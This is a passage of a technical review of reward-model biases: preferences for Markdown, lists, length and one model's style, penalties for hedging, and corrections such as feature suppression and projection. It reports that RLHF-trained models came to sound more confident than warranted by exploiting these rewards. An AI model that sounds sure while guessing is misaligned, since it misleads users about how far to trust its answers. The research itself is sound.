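Formatting is harder to handle than length because many answers have none. If no answer in a training batch contains bold text, every count is zero and the correlation is undefined. The researchers therefore used a method they call reordering, which grouped pairs by whether they contained the formatting pattern and skipped the extra loss for batches without it.

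| Correction | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads for bold, without reordering | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two heads for bold, with reordering | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
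| Two heads for both, with reordering | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Deleting the formatted pairs removed both preferences but lowered accuracy in every category. The two-headed model reduced bias about as much without this loss of accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that deletion leaves some bias behind, but the loss of data is the stronger objection. Their evidence is that the filtered model in the planting experiment favoured bold text 57.5% of the time. That is barely outside the range expected by chance, and the figure in this second experiment was 49%.

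The two-headed model removes the correlation between quality and lists even where lists make answers better, as in instructions for changing a tyre. This test could not reveal that drawback, because the researchers excluded the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had the formatting. A reward model that had stopped rewarding useful lists would have scored just as well.

### Reward models and judges in 2026

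GPT-4 Turbo and the Llama 3 models in these experiments are now old. Many newer tests use the RM-Bench benchmark. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains that each correct and incorrect answer in RM-Bench has a short version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version in Markdown. On Easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. On Normal pairs the styles match, and on Hard pairs the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three, and guessing would score 50%.

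In *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), six reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 88.1% on Easy pairs and 46.2% on Hard ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports a similar gap for a larger reward model, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, which scored 92.8% on Easy pairs and 52.4% on Hard ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Source |
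|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six 8B models, average | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | Sun and colleagues |
| The same, with Markdown features suppressed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | Sun and colleagues |
| INF-ORM 70B | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% | Shinoda and colleagues |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | Shinoda and colleagues |
| FsfairX, corrected for length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | Shinoda and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | Wang and colleagues |
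| Gemma 2 9B, with training pairs reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | Wang and colleagues |

These gaps reflect both length and Markdown. Two of the three kinds of Hard pair compare a short correct answer with a detailed incorrect one, and only the third compares plain text with Markdown at similar length. Correcting FsfairX's scores for length alone reversed its bias, so it did better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. Length therefore accounts for much of what the benchmark measures, although the correction may also have removed some of Markdown's effect, because Markdown symbols add a few characters.

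Sun and colleagues isolated Markdown more directly. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then delete only the Markdown symbols. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find readable features, to identify ten features in each reward model that responded to the symbols, and set those features to zero during scoring. The average gap between Easy and Hard fell from 42 points to 30. The remaining gap may come from length, or from effects of Markdown that the ten features did not capture. The same method worked on politeness. Adding a few polite phrases to the worse answers had lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the relevant features raised it to 66.0%.

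Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They estimated how each training pair affected performance on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model, aiming for higher accuracy on Hard pairs at the expense of Easy ones. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. With a more detailed target, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard and fell by 5.6 on Easy, but it also fell by 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

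Better data may reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, best resisted length and formatting bias on RM-Bench. But a small model from the family did badly on a different test in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which used Arena votes where people had chosen the shorter answer and it had no more formatting than the other. The Skywork model agreed with these voters only 22.9% of the time, and five reward models averaged 33%. Scores below 50% suggest that the models favour the longer or more formatted answer, but selecting votes this way makes the models look worse than they are. If longer answers are usually better, votes for the shorter one will include unusually many careless choices.

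LLM judges can also strongly prefer Markdown. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared Markdown with plain prose in 30 pairs with identical content. Four of the five LLM judges chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and two human annotators averaged 57%. Thirty pairs are too few to show that people are indifferent to Markdown, but the judges at the top of the range clearly favoured it more than these two annotators did.

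### Rewards for one model's style

Lists and bold text are the most visible parts of a language model's style, which also includes its usual phrases and sentence structures. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour or penalise the styles of particular language models. They tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

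They measured how typical an answer is of a language model by how probable that model finds its text. Some text is probable under every model, so they subtracted the median for the others:

style score for model m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other models

A positive score means that the answer resembles m's writing more than the other models' writing. The researchers calculated this score for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. They then correlated it with each reward model's scores.

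The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, with some styles linked to higher rewards and others to lower ones. At that level, resemblance to one model's style accounts for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. The newest reward models were no less affected than the oldest.

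Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates the rewards, but quality could explain part of the result because this test used natural answers rather than matched pairs. If one language model tends to write better answers, text that resembles its writing may deserve a higher score. The correlations persisted when the researchers changed the set of language models and the way they measured probability, but neither change controlled for quality.

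If the effect is real, a policy can score well because the reward model favours the way the policy already writes. Zhang and colleagues suspected a similar effect when they ranked chat models with their two-headed reward model, which was built from Llama. Correcting for bold text and lists moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up two places to first, but a small Llama model still ranked above a version of GPT-4.

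## Where reward models and people disagree about rewritten answers

Removing a list or bold text from an answer can show whether a reward model favours that formatting, but not whether people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models, LLM judges and people on the same rewritten pairs. They tested list-like structure, length, sycophancy, jargon (technical vocabulary the reader doesn't need) and vagueness (mentioning many points without saying anything specific about them).

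### Rewriting an answer twice

The pairs come from RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues. Here GPT-4o added a feature to an ordinary answer and then removed it, and the researchers compared the two rewrites.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer, since the first letter of a film review should not affect its score. They misspelled words only in reviews that began with a vowel, then had the reward model FsfairX score the reviews. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make it seem that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two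 rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers misspelled more words, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

RATE can't remove a side effect of rewriting that occurs in only one direction, and the vagueness pairs may have one. To add vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a broad overview that mentioned many aspects without detail. To remove it, they asked for more depth on the most relevant aspect. In their printed example about research on clarifying questions, the specific version is in paragraphs and the vague version is a bulleted list. A reward model could choose the vague version because of its bullets.

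### Skew and miscalibration

Skew is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the version with the feature. Human skew is the share in which most annotators prefer that version. Miscalibration usually means that probabilities don't match observed frequencies, but here it means the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of annotators disagree.

Five invented pairs show how the two measures differ:

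| Question | Score, plain version | Score, structured version | Reward model's choice | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I change a tyre? | 1.2 | 2.0 | Structured | Structured |
| What should I pack for a week's camping? | 0.5 | 1.9 | Structured | Structured |
| What can I write to a grieving friend? | 1.4 | 1.6 | Structured | Plain |
| Which documents do I need to rent a flat? | 0.8 | 0.6 | Plain | Structured |
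| What are the benefits of exercise? | 2.1 | 2.4 | Structured | Structured |

The reward model scores the structured version higher in four of the five pairs, and people also prefer it in four, so both have a skew of 80%. They disagree about the grieving friend and the documents, so miscalibration is 40%. A reward model can therefore favor lists as often as people do, but favor them on questions where people don't. Neither measure reflects the size of a preference, and neither do the win rates in the pattern-removal tests.

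### Questions, annotators and models

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for structure, length and jargon were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, 78 of them written by people.

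Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the features. Three people compared each pair of responses. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice. Their instructions were to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which may have made them more sensitive to lists than someone who just wanted an answer.

The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They had already defined vagueness as a flaw and probably recognised which version was meant to have it, so their verdicts are weaker evidence of what ordinary users prefer.

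The annotators often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, after dropping ties and three-way splits. This rate implies that votes were unanimous on 57% of the remaining pairs for vagueness, 42% for structure, 32% for jargon, 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. Three people choosing at random between the two versions would be unanimous 25% of the time, or less often if they sometimes called a tie. The majority verdict on any one length or sycophancy pair therefore means little, though the average over all pairs can still be informative.

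This noise also raises miscalibration. If 60% of people prefer one version of an answer, most of a random group of three annotators will still prefer the other version 35% of the time. A reward model that had correctly learned the general preference would count as wrong in each of those cases.

The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the Skywork dataset. The LLM judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All seven models are now old. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the Skywork models' successors strongly resist style biases on benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure agreement with people on matched pairs.

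### Where the choices matched

These are the results for the reward models:

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration of 39.4% across the five features. Bharadwaj and colleagues give two figures for structure, 12.6% and the roughly 15% mentioned earlier.

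Reward models chose the technical version slightly less than half the time, so they did not favour jargon in absolute terms. Their choices look biased towards it only because people chose it so rarely. If people and reward models had picked independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the pairs. They actually disagreed on over 50%, so the reward models' choices between technical and simple wording bore no useful relation to people's.

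The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, but they also differed on sycophancy. They chose the more sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it less often than people did, so a finding about one kind of automatic evaluator may not apply to the other.

The human result for length seems to contradict PRISM, where longer answers received higher ratings. This may be because the longer PRISM answers could contain more information, while Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and "change *nothing* else", which encourages padding. The PRISM answers were also short, so people may have had more reason to want more detail. If either explanation is right, people probably reward length largely for the information that usually comes with it.

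For lists, by contrast, people strongly preferred the more structured answer in the matched pairs, where the extra content that often accompanies a list should have mattered much less. This makes the preference for lists in natural data harder to explain as a preference for fuller answers. However, the rewriting instruction asked only for a "more structured" answer, so headings and clearer organisation may have contributed as well as bullets.

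### What agreement says about spurious features

Even when people share a reward model's preference for lists, that preference can still be spurious, because a majority vote doesn't measure true quality. But a developer needs more evidence to remove a preference that people share. Correcting for jargon is justified simply because it moves the reward model towards people's choices. Reducing the preference for structure moves the model away from those choices, so the developer needs separate evidence that people are choosing badly.

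The average agreement also hides some failures. Excluding ties left 95 structure pairs. If people and reward models both chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, each chose the plain version in about ten pairs. A miscalibration of 12.6% then means about 12 disagreements, split equally between the two directions. So when people preferred the plain version, the reward models still chose the structured one in about six cases out of ten. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but these cases matter most to someone who doesn't want a list.

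A developer could therefore train the reward model to keep its preference on most questions and recognise the exceptions, rather than remove the preference altogether. The two overall numbers can't show what the exceptions have in common, but the annotators' written explanations might.

### Who chose the training answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the reward models' preferences to the Skywork training data. In pairs where only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. They attribute these choices to human annotators, but people supplied only a small part of the labels.

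Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the original 81,973 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Share | What determined the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule about refusals |

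Liu and colleagues list the annotator for WildGuardMix as "Human", which is doubtful. They marked refusals as chosen for harmful prompts and rejected for harmless ones, so nobody had to compare the two answers. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) produced most of the training answers by telling language models to refuse or comply, then used GPT-4 to check the results. People labelled the separate test set and audited 500 of GPT-4's labels.

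That leaves HelpSteer2, with about 9% of the pairs, as the only clear source of human preferences. The share is similar in the later version that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, which has about 77,000 pairs. If their sample was random, only about 230 of its 2,500 pairs reflect people's ratings.

The 65.5% figure therefore mostly describes ArmoRM's choices. In the pattern-removal tests, ArmoRM neither favoured nor penalised lists but strongly favoured bold text. The advantage of lists in Skywork may come from bold text or better content in the answers with lists. Half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems, where a numbered solution may show more of the working. Some users also ask for lists. GPT-4o labelled which prompts did so, but the 65.5% figure combines requested and unrequested lists.

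Since another model supplied most of the labels, they may have differed from people's preferences to begin with. A reward model that copied them quite accurately could then accept far more jargon than people do. The natural pairs and the rewritten ones are too different to settle whether the disagreements came from the labels or from the reward models distorting what they learned from them. The two smallest reward models had also learned from other preference data before Skywork, which could have contributed.

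The reward models mostly came to share people's preference for lists without learning it from people directly. ArmoRM or GPT-4 may have passed on preferences from earlier human data, or structured answers may have been better by several standards.

### Correlations with opposite signs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in each feature between two answers correlates with the choice between them. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for one strong reward model. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature, while the reward model was more likely to choose it.

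The strength of a prediction also isn't proportional to the correlation. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation they account for, which is about 1.4% for people and 13% for the model, or about nine times as much. For length, the correlations were −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model, so length predicted almost nothing about people's choices and a good deal about the model's.

The average correlation across the five features, −0.12, hides the result for lists. People's choices correlated positively with structure, so the other four correlations must average below −0.12. A reader who saw only the overall average could conclude that people mildly dislike lists.

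### Adding counterexamples to the training data

To reduce the disagreements, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. For lists, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels the answers in the Skywork pairs according to whether they are lists.
2. The researchers select pairs in which neither answer is a list.
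3. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to make it more structured.
4. The original chosen answer and the restructured rejected answer form a new pair, with the same one marked as chosen.
5. The existing reward model trains further on 750 such pairs, along with 250 examples from Chatbot Arena that include lists about as often as the original data.

The Bradley–Terry loss shows why this can weaken a preference. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, which gives a loss of 0.31. If restructuring raises the rejected answer's score by 1.5 points, the rejected answer leads by half a point and the loss rises to 0.97. Training can then reduce the loss by shrinking the bonus the model gives to structure.

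But the chosen answer in each new pair was already better before GPT-4o changed the rejected one. None of these pairs shows a list improving an answer, so training on them pushes the reward model towards penalising lists in general rather than judging when they help. Only the 250 added examples counteract this. GPT-4o also rewrote only the rejected answer, and only once, so the reward model could learn to penalise other signs of GPT-4o's rewriting. RATE avoids this problem in the test pairs.

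The changes varied considerably by feature:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Jargon and vagueness account for all of the improvement in miscalibration, since the other three changes add up to a small increase. Half of the evidence for the method's success therefore comes from the vagueness pairs that the researchers judged themselves.

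For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models originally chose the structured version as often as people did, so lowering that rate to about 80% left them ten points below people. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to this overcorrection, a problem that affects other corrections too. The interval for the change includes zero, so the rise could be due to chance, but there was little room for improvement. For sycophancy, the reward models already chose the agreeable version less often than people did, and the extra training widened the gap.

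The researchers then trained reward models on new pairs, with 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness and none for structure or sycophancy. For length, skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% and miscalibration fell by 3.6 points. For jargon, skew fell from 47.5% to just over 23% and miscalibration by 15.1 points. For vagueness, skew fell from about 61% to 38.5% and miscalibration by 17.9 points. Scores on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9% on average.

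## Why "I'm not entirely sure" lowers an answer's reward

The five features in those matched pairs did not include hedging. Vagueness comes closest, but a specific answer can still open with "I'm not entirely sure". Researchers have mostly studied hedging with short factual questions, where they know the right answer and can tell whether a reward model gives a lower score because of an error or only because of the wording.

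### Plain, confident and doubtful answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, to score replies to questions about capital cities. The replies used 30 phrasings that chat models often produce. Plain replies ("It's...") scored 4.03 on average, confident ones ("I'm certain it's...") 0.82 and doubtful ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these gaps correspond to a predicted 99.7% chance that an annotator would choose a plain reply over a doubtful one, and a 96% chance that they would choose it over a confident one.

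These scores don't fully match how much people trust each kind of wording. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of replies from a fictional AI agent and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain replies 86% of the time, confident ones 89% and doubtful ones 10%. They treated plain statements much like confident ones, but the reward model scored the two very differently.

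The researchers then searched the four datasets behind the reward model, which include Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Confident wording appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and doubtful wording in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In pairwise comparisons, annotators chose doubtful texts 8% less often than confident ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators disfavoured doubt rather than favouring certainty. But annotators also chose confident texts 9% less often than plain ones, so the evidence that they particularly disliked doubt comes mainly from the comparison between doubtful and confident texts.

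These differences are all small. If 9% means nine percentage points, it corresponds to a Bradley–Terry bonus of about 0.18, while the reward model scored plain replies 5.9 points higher than doubtful ones. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one "maybe" matters less in a long text than in a five-word reply. The doubtful texts may also have been worse in other ways, and in the seven datasets described earlier, most penalties for hedging coincided with a failure to answer. One of the four datasets is synthetic, as its name indicates, so some labels may not reflect a person's choice.

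Training on such scores should make models sound more confident, and Zhou and colleagues found this in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Before RLHF, the models used more doubtful wording than confident wording, and the reverse was true afterward.

### Judging with the right answer to hand

People may dislike expressions of doubt only when they can't check an answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a test in which nine people marked answers right or wrong with a reference answer in front of them. Each person saw 100 answers in a plain, confident or doubtful version. The wording made almost no difference to their accuracy, which was 87.3% for the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the doubtful one.

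Doubtful wording misled several LLM judges, even though they had the same reference answers. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form and 47.8% when they expressed doubt. GPT-4o's acceptance rate as a judge fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly. In a separate comparison without reference answers, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding doubtful phrases to GPT-4o's answers reduced this to 22.8%.

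The human result doesn't contradict the small penalty in the preference data, because the tasks differ. Someone marking a quiz can ignore everything except the answer, but a person choosing between two pieces of advice may reasonably want the more definite one, or may have no way to guess which is right except by how confident each sounds.

### Confidence as a number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numeric confidence scores instead of verbal hedges. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench and compared the rewards for high scores (7 to 10) and low scores (0 to 3) on the same answer. The reward models consistently favoured high confidence, even on answers labelled as rejected in the benchmark.

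Their main correction, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on four versions of each pair: the chosen answer with high and low confidence, and the rejected answer with high and low confidence. The loss is

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The loss is smallest when high confidence raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Training with this loss needs no new labels, but "chosen" only means better than the alternative. If both answers are wrong, the loss still rewards confidence in one of them.

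PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It scores the answer without its confidence line, then adjusts that score:

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the recent average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9, and 1.2 if it is 0.1. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9, and 0.8 at 0.1. Higher confidence therefore raises the reward for answers that score above average and lowers it for answers that score below.

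Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with each method and tested it on six datasets. These are the results for direct answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test:

| Training | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3% | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| PPO-M | 12.1% | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 4.6% | 0.58 | 77.0% |

In this setting, both corrections reduced calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right) on all six datasets. PPO-M had mixed effects on AUC, which here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, raising it on three datasets and lowering it on three. A model that is right 77% of the time and always states 77% confidence has no calibration error, but a user can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check. Much of the reduction in calibration error may come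 from the model just stating lower confidence overall, without separating right answers from wrong ones any better.

### Hedged right answers against direct wrong ones

Fein and colleagues tested verbal hedges on the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and another newer reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. They also tested the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, which is built from DeBERTa, a small language model. The questions came from four benchmarks of arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is 12.") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12.").

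The researchers take this as the correct ranking, from highest score to lowest:

1. right and direct
2. right but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

Under this ranking, a reward model may score a right answer lower for hedging, but must still score it above a wrong one. In practice, the models often scored the wrong answer higher. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy at picking the right one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the arithmetic questions, the Skywork model built from Llama preferred the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

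All five models also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones on average, the reverse of the ranking. The only exception among the 20 model-benchmark pairs was the Allen Institute model, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

Opening a very short answer with this phrase is an extreme case of hedging because it casts doubt on the whole answer. A longer answer might hedge only one part, as in "the dose is certain, but I'm less sure about the timing". The phrase also adds seven words to an answer that may have only four. In a separate experiment, padding a right answer to nearly three times its length made the four newer models less likely to pick it, so the added length might contribute to the penalty. Comparing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

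### Removing the direction for hedging

A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, called an activation, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If hedging shifts the activation in roughly the same direction for every answer, erasing that direction should remove hedging's effect on the score. Fein and colleagues erase it in three steps.

They first collect activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, using 500 questions from most of the benchmarks. Next, they subtract the average for direct answers from the average for hedged ones and rescale the difference to a length of 1. This gives a direction p. Finally, whenever the reward model scores an answer, they remove the part of its activation h that lies along p:

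h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets how much of that to remove. Setting α to 1 removes all of it. The reward model then computes its score from h′ instead of h, with no retraining.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the score is the first minus the second. Direct answers average (1, 1) and hedged ones average (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). For a correct, direct answer with activation h = (3, 1), p · h is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which scores 2.52.

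| Answer | Activation | Score before | Activation after removal | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, direct | (3, 1) | 2.0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 2.52 |
| Right, hedged | (6, 5) | 1.0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 2.52 |
| Wrong, direct | (2.5, 1) | 1.5 | (1.12, −0.84) | 1.96 |
| Wrong, hedged | (5.5, 5) | 0.5 | (1.12, −0.84) | 1.96 |

Before removal, the wrong direct answer outscores the right hedged one 1.5 to 1. Afterwards, both right answers outscore both wrong ones. The hedge no longer affects the score, because in this example it shifts every activation by the same amount. In a real model the shift varies with the question and answer, so some preference for or against the hedge remains.

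The method depends on hedging having one main direction, which Fein and colleagues tested separately. A simple classifier distinguished hedged from direct answers by their activations, with an AUC between 0.81 and 1.00 depending on the reward model. After they removed a single direction, a new classifier's AUC was only 0.52 to 0.56, close to chance.

### What removal changed

The figures below are simple averages over the four benchmarks.

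| Reward model | Hedged version preferred when both are wrong, before | After | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |

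The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, and four of the five models came to prefer hedged wrong answers on average. The remaining preference also depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. Before removal, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version of a right answer 98% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 94% on those it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 65% and 39%. The strong bias against hedging had hidden this difference, which a developer would want the score to reflect.

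General accuracy hardly changed. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models' scores changed by 0.6 points or less. The DeBERTa model's score fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, but it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Fein and colleagues also tested ordinary answers from the same benchmark. They found 257 cases in which removing the direction changed which answer a reward model preferred, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for those they replaced, so the direction captures more than one fixed phrase. But overall accuracy hardly moved, so about as many of these changes must have been for the worse as for the better.

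Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the scores. For one Skywork model, removal reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. This has much the same effect as multiplying β by four, so a developer would have to lower β to keep training as strong as before. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores, so their results don't show whether a chat model would hedge more sensibly.

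### Removing too much

When Fein and colleagues tried the method on stated confidence, full removal sometimes did harm. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They correlated that label with whether the model ranked the right answer first without a label. A higher correlation means the model favours confident labels more on questions it can answer.

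| Reward model | No removal | Half removal (α = 0.5) | Full removal (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but cut it by more than half for both Llama models. Fein and colleagues suggest that in models with little bias towards high confidence, the removed directions also carry information about whether the answer is right, so removing them discards that information. The best removal strength differs between models, so a developer needs questions with known answers to choose it.

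### How much doubt justifies a hedge

The ranking depends on whether an answer is right, which the policy can't know for certain when it writes one. At best, it can estimate the chance. Suppose that an answer has probability q of being right, and that a reward model gives the four versions these scores: a (right, direct), b (right, hedged), c (wrong, hedged) and d (wrong, direct). On average, a hedge costs q(a − b) and saves (1 − q)(c − d). If the scores follow the ranking, hedging raises the average score when

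q < (c − d) / ((c − d) + (a − b))

If answers are scored 2, 1, 0 and −1, following Fein and colleagues' ranking, hedging earns a higher average reward when the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. Changing the last score from −1 to −3 keeps the ranking but raises that cutoff to 75%. A reward model can therefore match the ranking perfectly and still teach a policy to hedge too much or too little.

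Before correction, the tested models usually scored c below d, so hedging lost points on wrong answers as well as right ones. In those cases hedging lowers the expected reward at every value of q, and a policy earns the most reward by sounding sure even when it is guessing. The correction removes most of this penalty. It doesn't set a sensible cutoff for hedging, because the cutoff depends on the small score differences that remain, and Fein and colleagues report how often each version won but not by how much.

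*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes setting the cutoff deliberately. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, so the formula gives a cutoff of λ/(1 + λ). For homework help, the paper suggests setting λ to 1, which means a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. For medical diagnosis, it suggests 100, which means the model should be more than 99% sure. This scheme is about withholding an answer. A hedged answer still gives the user something to check, so its cutoff may be different.

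Marvin's game shows what warranted and unwarranted hedges are worth to the person reading them. In later versions, players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking it up. When Marvin hedged only on wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time over 50 rounds. Zhou and colleagues then added five misleading replies to the first 20 rounds:

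| Marvin's behaviour | Right decisions in the rounds with misleading replies | Right decisions in later, reliable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident about some wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Doubtful about some right answers | 66% | 98% |

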